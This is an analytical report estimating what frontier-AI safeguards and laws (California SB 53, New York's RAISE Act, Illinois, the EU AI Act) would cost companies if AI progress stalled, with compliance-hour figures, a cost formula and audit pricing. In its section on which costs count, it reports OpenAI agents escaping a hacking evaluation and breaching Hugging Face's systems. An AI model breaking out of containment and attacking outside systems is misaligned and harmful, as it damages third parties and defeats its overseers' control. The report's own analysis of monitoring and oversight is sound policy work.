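# What it would cost to keep frontier AI safeguards if AI progress had stalled

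## What are the safeguards, and when would they be unneeded?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In the autumn of 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent severe harm from these models, such as help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or an AI system acting outside its operators' control. The companies that build the models chose some of these measures, and governments have recently imposed others by law.

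Companies and legislators designed many safeguards for systems more dangerous than those available at the time, because they expected capabilities to keep growing. If that growth had stopped in late 2026 and the safeguards had stayed in place, part of the testing, paperwork, delay and restriction would impose costs to guard against abilities that no system has. Measurements from late 2026 suggest that progress had not stalled, so this scenario is hypothetical. Estimating its cost still requires defining what the safeguards are, what would count as a stall, and which costs a stall would make wasteful.

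### Frameworks, laws and testing bodies

The oldest of these safeguards are the companies' own policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Under both, the company describes a dangerous ability before any of its models has it, tests new models for it, and commits to stronger protections once a model shows it. The level of ability that triggers those protections is called a capability threshold.

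OpenAI's April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open a new route to severe harm, and the safeguards must then start while it is still in development. They include classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), limits on who can use the model's full abilities, monitoring of what the model does inside the company, and tighter security to prevent theft of its parameters.

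Anthropic's policy also has a threshold based on how quickly models improve, whereas most thresholds concern what a model can do. Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on the version of the policy in force since July 2026. Cotra works at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and wrote in a personal capacity. Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and when the automation of that research, rather than more computing power, is a plausible cause. A company whose models had stopped improving could therefore not newly cross it.

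Legislators later turned some of the companies' promises into legal duties, chiefly to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They did so through the European Union's AI Act, California's frontier AI law of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Which models are covered mostly depends on the amount of computation used in training, with thresholds of 10^25 operations for the EU's strictest duties on general-purpose models and 10^26 in California. A compute threshold is easy to check but only a rough stand-in for danger. It works tolerably well as long as larger training runs produce more capable models. In a stall, developers could keep training ever larger models that were no more capable than the last, and every one would fall under the law.

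Governments also test models. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, inside the Commerce Department. Both test models for abilities such as hacking or helping with weapons, often before release and largely by agreement with the developers. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it can demand documents as well as run tests.

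Private evaluators do similar work, on terms that the companies set. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. The magazine judged the arrangement far from meeting the independence standards for bank examiners. A third-party audit in the strict sense goes further, because an independent body checks whether a developer follows its safety framework.

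### What counts as a stall

A stall is a lasting halt in the growth of what the best AI systems can do. A few quiet months between releases don't count. The best systems have to include models that companies have built but not released, because a company's research can advance quickly while its public models show no progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's work, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that unreleased models change the picture of how fast AI is progressing. From public models alone, he writes, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump, and the unreleased models overturn that reading.

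"What systems can do" also depends on the prompts and tools used with a model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The experiment used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, run it, and strip out its safeguards. In an offline test environment, it compromised six recent versions of the Firefox browser. It failed against Chrome, but the researchers thought better prompting or a stronger model might change that. So a model can become more dangerous for a while even if its parameters never change, and progress has truly stalled only when gains from better prompts and tools have run out too.

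The stall applies only to the most capable models. Weaker and cheaper models could keep catching up with them, and abilities that a few companies control when the stall begins would later reach many more people.

People often suspect a stall when one method of training yields less progress than it used to. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of writing to predict the next piece of text, and for years labs got much of their progress by making that stage bigger. The disappointment over GPT-5 in 2025 fed the suspicion that this had stopped working. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since published the company's record of pretraining progress, measured by log-perplexity. Log-perplexity is −(1/N) Σ log p_i, where N is the number of pieces in a text the model did not see in training and p_i is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came i-th. A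 lower value means better prediction.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The models improved a great deal in that time through post-training (further training after the text-prediction stage) and through learning to reason at length before answering. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. These comparisons are uncertain because scores depend on how a developer splits text into pieces, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI admits that there was little unseen text. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on the economics of AI scaling, worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. But if the graph is even roughly right, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for most of three years while its models kept getting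 better by other means. A stall would mean that those other means had also stopped producing gains.

Slow economic effects can also be mistaken for a stall in AI progress. Richard Hanania, an American political commentator, wrote in November 2026 that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI had clearly been right, which made the absence of faster growth and large job losses all the more puzzling. Replying to a critic who had cited fast-rising capability measures, Hanania said that those who regard AI as a normal technology prefer to look at market indicators. The phrase comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of products that use them, and both from adoption, which has to wait for reorganisation, regulation and proof of reliability.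 On this view, capabilities could climb for years while the economy changed no faster than it did with earlier technologies.

Slow adoption reduces some dangers, since an AI system cannot mismanage a power grid it doesn't control. But it does little to stop an attacker, who needs only one capable model and doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise around AI. Flat productivity figures are therefore weak evidence that a safeguard is no longer needed.

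### Where things stood in late 2026

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 9 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart and colleagues. They placed this above the trend since late 2024, when labs began adding a reasoning feature to their models, but cautioned that it was just one data point. The trend is about 14 points a year, and in a stall the rate would be near zero. By OpenAI's own tracking, its internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

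The most striking evidence of continued growth is also the hardest to check. Four METR researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that number very uncertain. It was confident that faster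 growth in training computation did not explain the change. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it had revised its view of the bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in that finding.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR also acknowledged that the index favors tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would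 make later progress look faster by comparison. METR gave almost no weight to polls in which staff guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive.

OpenAI's figures are more modest, and it published more of the data behind them. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) found only a small increase in the company's rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, as Mother Jones noted. It also found that agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over to agents.

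Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses workplace data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks overstate both what AI can do now and how fast it will improve. Naam finds that the length of real work tasks OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. This is a serious objection to forecasts of the fastest growth, and benchmarks probably do favour tidy tasks over messy ones. But Naam argues that growth is slower than forecast, and neither he nor anyone on the other side of the dispute reports that it has stopped.

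### Which costs count

We count a cost only if no one would pay it without the safeguard and the safeguard addresses dangers beyond those existing models pose. Existing models are the best models at the time progress stalled, whether or not they had been released.

Spending counts as a cost of the safeguards only if nobody would otherwise pay for it, which excludes a good deal. A company that sells AI to banks would secure its servers and test its products whatever its safety policy required. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to protect commercial secrets, and it would guard its models' parameters against theft for the same reason. Security is therefore a cost of the safeguards only where it goes beyond what the company would buy for commercial reasons.

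Limits on help with cyberattacks fail the other half of the rule, because the danger is already present. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when a large group of them escaped the exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and published its findings on 26 August. Mother Jones treats the attack as a prominent case of a wider tendency in frontier models to put evaluation scores ahead of what their designers want. No user had asked for the attack, so the breach bears most directly on how companies contain their agents. But it also shows that models of 2026 can break into real systems, and cyber limits exist to keep people from misusing that ability.

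Epoch's Firefox experiment supports the same conclusion. The model, which anyone can download, needed no human input and cost about $1,000 to run for each version of the browser. A stall would leave this ability in place and probably spread it, so the total excludes the costs of refusing or vetting cyber requests. Limits on a company's own models may achieve little when a free model can do the work, but that objection concerns whether the safeguard works, and it would apply equally if capabilities were advancing quickly.

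Monitoring for fully automated AI research is at least partly different. It addresses the fear that AI systems could come to design their own successors without human help, so that their capabilities outgrow anyone's means of controlling them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, with a full automated researcher as the goal for March 2028. People still set the research priorities. According to Infobae, Anthropic staff told METR that research there also advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. If AI abilities had stalled at that point, the full automated researcher would never arrive, and companies would have no reason to keep measuring how close they were to building one.

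Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra believes it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. If a company crosses a threshold shortly before progress stops, the protections it triggers would stay on after the acceleration that justified them has ended.

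Some monitoring of research agents would also still be needed in a stall. By mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, iXBT reported, and the Hugging Face breach started inside a company's own evaluation. Watching what such agents do protects against a danger that already exists, but there would be no point in estimating how much they speed up the next generation of models. When one safeguard does both jobs, the tally should include only the part that a company could drop without weakening its protection against existing models.

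METR's work in 2026 divides neatly along this line. The cost total excludes its investigation of the breach but would include its assessment of Anthropic if METR kept repeating it after a stall. That assessment took four people eleven weeks, or 44 researcher-weeks, not counting Anthropic's own staff time. Most cases will be harder to divide, because a company's monitoring team does not keep separate accounts for present and future dangers, so somebody has to estimate the split.

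### Adding the costs up over time

Safeguards cost money at different moments, and a stall could last two years or twenty. The total for a safeguard that people keep for T years after progress stops is

C(T) = F + Σ (R_t + D_t − B_t) / (1 + d)^t, where the sum runs over years t = 1 to T.

F is the one-off cost of setting up the safeguard, such as writing a framework, building a classifier or recruiting inspectors. It counts toward the total cost of the mistake, but anyone deciding after the stall whether to keep the safeguard should treat F as zero, because that money can't be recovered.

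R_t is the recurring cost in year t, such as salaries, annual reports and repeated tests. D_t is the triggered cost, which arises only when a model crosses a threshold, typically because a release is delayed while engineers add protections. Under capability thresholds, D_t should fall towards zero in a stall, because no new model has a dangerous ability that earlier ones lacked. Compute thresholds would keep triggering it, because more developers each year could afford a training run above a fixed limit if computing capacity kept growing at anything like its recent pace. Epoch estimates that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

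B_t stands for side benefits, which reduce the total. For example, monitoring may catch ordinary software faults, and an outside assessment of the pace of progress is one of the few ways to learn that a stall has begun. That alone might justify the cost of the first assessment, but probably not of the tenth.

The discount rate d makes a future cost count for less than the same cost today. US government agencies have long used rates of 3% and 7% in their cost-benefit analyses. At 3%, a dollar due in ten years counts as 74 cents, and at 7% as 51 cents.

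In an example with invented figures, a safeguard costs 10 to set up and 4 a year to run, has side benefits worth 1 a year, and has a single triggered cost of 6 in the second year. At a discount rate of 5%, keeping it for three years costs 23.6 and keeping it for ten costs 38.6. The seven extra years add 15, or 1.5 times the set-up cost, even though they bring no new triggered costs.

C(T) is the cost if AI progress stalls. The expected cost is C(T) multiplied by the probability of a stall, and the evidence of late 2026 gives little reason to set that probability high for the near term. The formula also covers only costs that can be priced. Ground lost to China and damage to the credibility of later warnings might be larger losses, but putting either in dollars would require assumptions that affect the total more than all the other costs combined.

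## What do frontier AI laws cost the companies they cover?

Writing and filing documents should be among the easier safeguards to price, but existing estimates are rough. Some are agencies' guesses based on similar rules, some come from law firms advising clients, and some come from chatbots prompted to act as compliance officers. Even the highest estimate is well below 1% of revenue for a company large enough to be subject to all the duties. The dispute over what these estimates leave out is harder to settle.

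### Who is covered and what they must do

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 with a registration duty, but its framework and audit duties begin in January 2028. All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserve the heavier duties for "large" developers, whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Latham & Watkins says in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that the three sets of definitions are materially identical, so a company covered by one law is almost certainly covered by the others.

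Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies are covered for now. It also says that no existing model has passed 10^26 operations, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, cites Epoch AI's estimate that three had done so by May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). CSIS is probably the better source here because it names the models. Developers seldom publish how much computation they used, so all such counts are estimates.

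The table draws on Latham & Watkins and on Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The last column uses the three kinds of cost in the formula for C(T).

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it yearly | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | One-off to write, then recurring |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly machine-readable | Triggered |
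| Send the state a summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months | Recurring |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Triggered |
| Register and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No | Every two years | Every year | Recurring |
| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Recurring |
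| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | One-off, then recurring |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Triggered |

The framework is the largest document a company must write. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists ten subjects the framework must address. They include how the company sets its capability thresholds, what protections it adds when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it guards unreleased model parameters, and how it manages risks from its internal use of the models. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

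The report on each model takes less work. A developer below the revenue threshold has to give little more than a contact address, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, and its intended uses and restrictions. A large developer also summarizes its risk assessments and says how much outsiders took part in them. A system card, the document companies already publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains these items.

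Incident reports should be rare because the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's parameters or loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk" (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), and a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises that risk. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger. Even if no incident occurs, a company has to pay for a procedure and people on call to meet a 72-hour deadline.

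### The European rules and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act covers more models because its compute threshold is lower. CSIS counts around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, in addition to the three above. The EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models for coverage. Developers of covered models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Developers of both these and smaller general-purpose models must have technical documentation and a copyright policy.

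The Act describes these duties in broad terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Companies that sign the Code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already judged safe or they cannot find qualified experts. Writing the framework and the copyright policy is a one-off cost with yearly upkeep. Evaluations and documentation recur with each model, so they are triggered costs, as are incident reports. The Act allows fines on these developers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, far more than the states can impose.

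The White House accord of 29 September 2026 creates no comparable exposure, because it is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and it commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. If the signatories keep to it, the main new expense is the auditor, whom Illinois would have required them to hire from 2028 anyway, so the accord would bring that cost forward by a year or so and add some directors' time.

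### Hours, as agencies and chatbots estimate them

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, has tried harder than most to put hours on such duties. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, took official estimates for two California privacy provisions and a proposed federal reporting rule for advanced AI. He then told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and asked each how many hours a company would need. These are the hours per company in the first year:

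| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal reporting on advanced AI | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Rinehart concludes that official estimates may be systematically too low. Claude's estimates support that conclusion, and Grok's support it less strongly. ChatGPT's estimates were below the official figure for the federal rule and below most of the official range for automated decisions. For later years, all three chatbots' estimates exceeded California's projections. But a chatbot has no timesheets to consult and can only produce a number that resembles what people write about compliance, so when its estimate differs from an agency's, either could be wrong.

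The agencies' numbers are estimates too. California's economists reached 120 hours by talking to people in the industry. The federal figure began as a guess of 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the number of respondents at "between zero and 15 companies". Rinehart also cites a 2018 review of 200 paperwork estimates by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

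Of the three rules, the federal one is most like the frontier laws, since it called for quarterly reports from developers above a technical threshold. The figure of 333 hours is 5,000 hours divided by fifteen, the most companies the Bureau expected. If only the five to eight companies that Brookings counts had to report, the same total would be 625 to 1,000 hours each. Three trade associations told the Bureau that 5,000 hours was a significant underestimate. One executive estimated the burden at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, though her own company makes payment tools for shops that accept cryptocurrency and had no frontier model to report.

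Rinehart (2025) later applied the same method to a frontier law, the RAISE bill, in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. He reports that leading chatbots read the bill and estimated that compliance would take a frontier developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each year after that. He argues that the wide range shows how unpredictable the burden is, but it could equally show that chatbots are poor at this task.

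*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a public document, is probably one of those chatbot answers. Claude generated it in the role of compliance officer, and it is labeled as unverified. It estimates 2,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 a year afterwards. The link to Rinehart is inferred from the matching role and the matching upper figure for later years. The two texts describe different penalties, so they may be based on different drafts of the bill.

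The document breaks the work into eight items, which add up to 1,900 to 2,600 hours in the first year and 800 to 1,115 in later years. Its stated totals are higher, by nearly half for later years, and it doesn't explain the difference.

The bill also changed after Claude read it. New York dropped the annual audit, the whistleblower rules and a duty to have protocols in place before training starts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the final version cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Without the three dropped duties, Claude's items total 1,250 to 1,750 hours in the first year and 490 to 680 in later years. Those figures may be a little low because the final law added registration, which the document does not estimate.

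### A worked example in dollars

At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest estimate in the Claude document, 2,800 hours, costs $560,000. That is about 0.11% of the $500 million in revenue at which the heavier duties begin. The $200 rate is a middling assumption, since California's economists used a blended wage of $56.40 for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, and Rinehart found market rates of $148 for cybersecurity consultants and $395 for some software engineers. The share is 0.03% at $56.40 an hour and 0.22% at $395.

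The longer a stall lasts, the more the costs after the first year matter. At 1,600 hours a year, the recurring cost R is $320,000. The first year takes another 1,200 hours, which adds a one-off cost F of $240,000. At a 5% discount rate, complying for three years after progress stops costs a company about $1.1 million, and complying for ten years costs about $2.7 million. Using the trimmed and corrected hours would roughly halve these totals.

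Even the smaller estimates overstate the money that would be wasted by keeping the safeguards if AI progress had stalled. Reports on stolen models and cyberattacks would still be useful, and none of the estimates separates out the cost of producing them.

These sums are much smaller than the billions that often appear in debates on AI regulation, mostly because frontier AI laws cover far fewer companies. California's privacy rules could reach 52,326 businesses, and 120 hours for each at $56.40 an hour comes to $354 million in the first year. At $560,000 each, eight frontier developers would spend $4.5 million in total.

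The California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis of SB 53 (2025) estimates the bill's cost to the state but not to companies. California's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. The state's Government Operations Agency estimated that planning the public computing cluster that the bill created would cost $2.5 million. The cluster is research infrastructure, so its planning isn't a safeguard cost.

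California's taxpayers pay for enforcement, but New York and Illinois charge large developers proportionate shares of what their programs cost to run. If a program cost $2 million a year, as California's department expected, and five to eight companies split it evenly, each would pay $250,000 to $400,000. That fee could cost a company about as much as all the staff hours in the Claude document.

### Where the 17% comes from

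A much larger figure, an overhead of 17%, has been cited in discussions of AI regulation since 2021. It comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda et al., 2021), which the European Commission ordered while drafting the AI Act. The study considered a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and that the Act would class as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. It estimated that meeting five groups of requirements, from data quality and documentation to human oversight and accuracy, would cost €29,277, or 17% of the development cost.

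The Commission's proposal gave lower figures for the same €170,000 system, with €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is 5% to 9% of the €170,000.

The higher figure spread more widely. Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), written for the Center for Data Innovation, scaled the study's unit costs up to the European economy and estimated a cost of €31 billion over five years. The study's team objected that 17% described a company that had none of the required practices in place, and that it applied only to high-risk systems, a small share of the total. By then the percentage was circulating without reference to the €170,000 system, and could be mistaken for a general cost that AI rules add to AI development.

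The 17% figure does not transfer to frontier models. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and CSIS recounts that the EU rushed to add them after ChatGPT appeared, so neither the 17% nor the Commission's lower figures can include their cost. The percentage is also high partly because the imagined system cost only €170,000, while much of the cost of a framework or a filing is fixed. At the same rate, a developer that spends $100 million on a model would spend $17 million on compliance, about thirty times the highest chatbot estimate for the RAISE Act. Applying 17% to a frontier law would require a reason to think that the cost of documents grows in proportion to the cost of training.

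### What an audit would cost

Only the annual audit in Illinois could change these totals. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, describes it as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor with proven competence in frontier model safety, show it unredacted documents, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority.

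Nobody has yet carried out an audit under this law, so any price is a guess based on similar work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 44 researcher-weeks, or 1,760 hours at 40 hours a week. That time would cost $352,000 at $200 an hour, or $880,000 at $500 an hour, which is closer to what senior professional advisers charge. METR studied only the pace of progress, whereas an Illinois auditor has to review a whole framework and its internal controls. If that takes three times as long, the audit would cost about $2.6 million at the higher rate, or 0.5% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold.

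Other kinds of audit vary widely in cost. A SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant checks a technology company's security controls, usually costs tens of thousands of dollars. The largest listed American companies disclose financial audit fees in the tens of millions. Those financial audits trace money through hundreds of subsidiaries. An AI safety audit would not have to do that, so it seems plausible that one would cost several hundred thousand to a few million dollars.

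The depth of the audit will affect its cost more than the hourly rate will. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) sets out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if a developer tried to deceive the auditor. The Illinois law requires a yearly compliance check, which is near the bottom of that scale. The company's staff must also choose the auditor, prepare material and redact the report, which the Claude document estimated would take 300 to 400 hours in the first year.

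Audit prices could start high. Latham & Watkins warns that few auditors will be qualified at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical expertise and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. In a long stall the shortage should ease, since what auditors examine would stop changing and more firms could learn to do the work.

The audit would also cost close to its full price every year whether or not models improved, because checking whether a company followed the law and its own framework takes about as long when its models are no more dangerous than last year's. At $1 million a year, ten years of audits cost $7.7 million after discounting at 5%, nearly three times the $2.7 million for all the other paperwork. For eight companies, audits and paperwork together cost about $83 million over the decade.

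### What the hours leave out

Companies that oppose these laws usually worry more about legal liability than about time spent on paperwork. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

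The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued in a letter cited in the Senate's analysis that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague enough to make companies liable for what a model might enable rather than for anything it had done. Part of the letter concerned an earlier draft. The enacted text protects statements about risk that a company made reasonably and in good faith, which answers some of the objection, but no court has yet interpreted the definition.

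The fines are small for companies of this size. A 5% annual chance of a $3 million penalty in New York or Illinois has an expected cost of $150,000 a year. Lawyers' caution could cost more. A company that fears being held to its framework may review every public sentence about risk, or write a vaguer framework. Estimates of hours don't capture either effect.

The cost of leaked secrets is even harder to estimate. The laws let companies redact trade secrets, but California requires them to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can. The Chamber of Progress argued that even those descriptions could expose strategy or weaknesses to rivals and attackers. They may, but Anthropic's removal of most of the key evidence from METR's published report suggests that a determined company can withhold a lot. In Illinois, a developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises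 and forbid them to take notes.

Executives' time is easier to estimate, because the Claude document lists some of it: 60 to 80 hours for coordination among senior managers and 80 to 100 for training them, or 140 to 180 in all. At $200 an hour, that time costs at most $36,000. If an hour of a senior executive's attention is worth $2,000 to the company, it costs up to $360,000, and the first-year total for 2,800 hours rises from $560,000 to about $884,000. Illinois will take up more of executives' time, because its auditors will ask whether named senior people really run the safety program.

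Companies may also have to duplicate work to comply with what Levi and colleagues describe as an emerging patchwork of state laws. A single serious incident could require a company to notify California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's Department of Financial Services, two offices in Illinois and the European AI Office, with different deadlines and somewhat different required contents. However, Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that California's and New York's laws were similar enough that developers had so far avoided the substantial extra burden predicted by supporters of a single federal law. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with those two laws to need only modest adjustments for Illinois's later law, with no significant new spending for more than a year.

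Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many developers to adopt the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with European privacy law. These developers could then use one incident procedure everywhere, built for the shortest deadline, and the only duplicated work would be sending several versions of the same document. All three states also have provisions that can count compliance with an equivalent federal regime toward some of their own requirements. Illinois will accept a federal regime only if it includes independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

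### What the companies were doing already

Supporters of the laws answer that most of this cost existed before the laws did. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice. The bill's sponsors told the Senate that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They had an interest in saying so, but several provisions support them. The bill prescribes no particular tests, accepts existing system cards, and lets each company set its own thresholds.

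*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, a group that advocates stricter rules, objects that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify them, and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The low cost estimates for California and New York look about right, since even critics who want stricter rules agree with the law's sponsors that it demands little of companies. In Illinois, the annual audit is the main requirement that companies were not already meeting, and it is also the most expensive.

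This reply shows that the laws add little to what companies were already spending. The safeguards could still be expensive, because voluntary frameworks that guard against abilities no system has also cost money. Testing models and running classifiers also costs far more than writing the documents that describe this work.

A stall would also weaken the reply over time. In 2026 a large developer would probably publish a framework even without a law. Five years into a stall it might not, and the law would then be its only reason to keep paying for one. The added cost of the law would therefore rise from near zero toward the full cost of compliance, perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars a year per company in California and over $1 million where an auditor is required.

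Companies have one way to cut that bill themselves. Much of what California enforces is the company's own framework, which the company may rewrite if it publishes its reasons. A developer convinced that progress had stopped could drop its commitments to measure automated AI research, explain why, and stop paying for the measurements. Until legislators changed the law, it would still have to keep a framework covering all ten subjects, file its quarterly summaries and, in Illinois, pay the auditor.

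Some of what compliance spending pays for would still be useful if AI progress had stalled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on SB 53's first year, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. That evidence counts toward B, the side benefits in the formula for C(T). Legislators would need something like a run of yearly risk assessments showing no new dangerous abilities before they could repeal the rules with any confidence.

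## What do safeguards on the models themselves cost?

Filters, access limits and delays change what a company can sell and when. Developers have published figures for several of the resulting costs. They are more precise than any estimate of what legal compliance costs, but outsiders have checked very few of them.

### Filters on requests and answers

Classifier filters cut off an answer that looks like help with something forbidden, such as making a chemical weapon. They use extra computing on every exchange and stop some harmless ones, which is called over-refusal.

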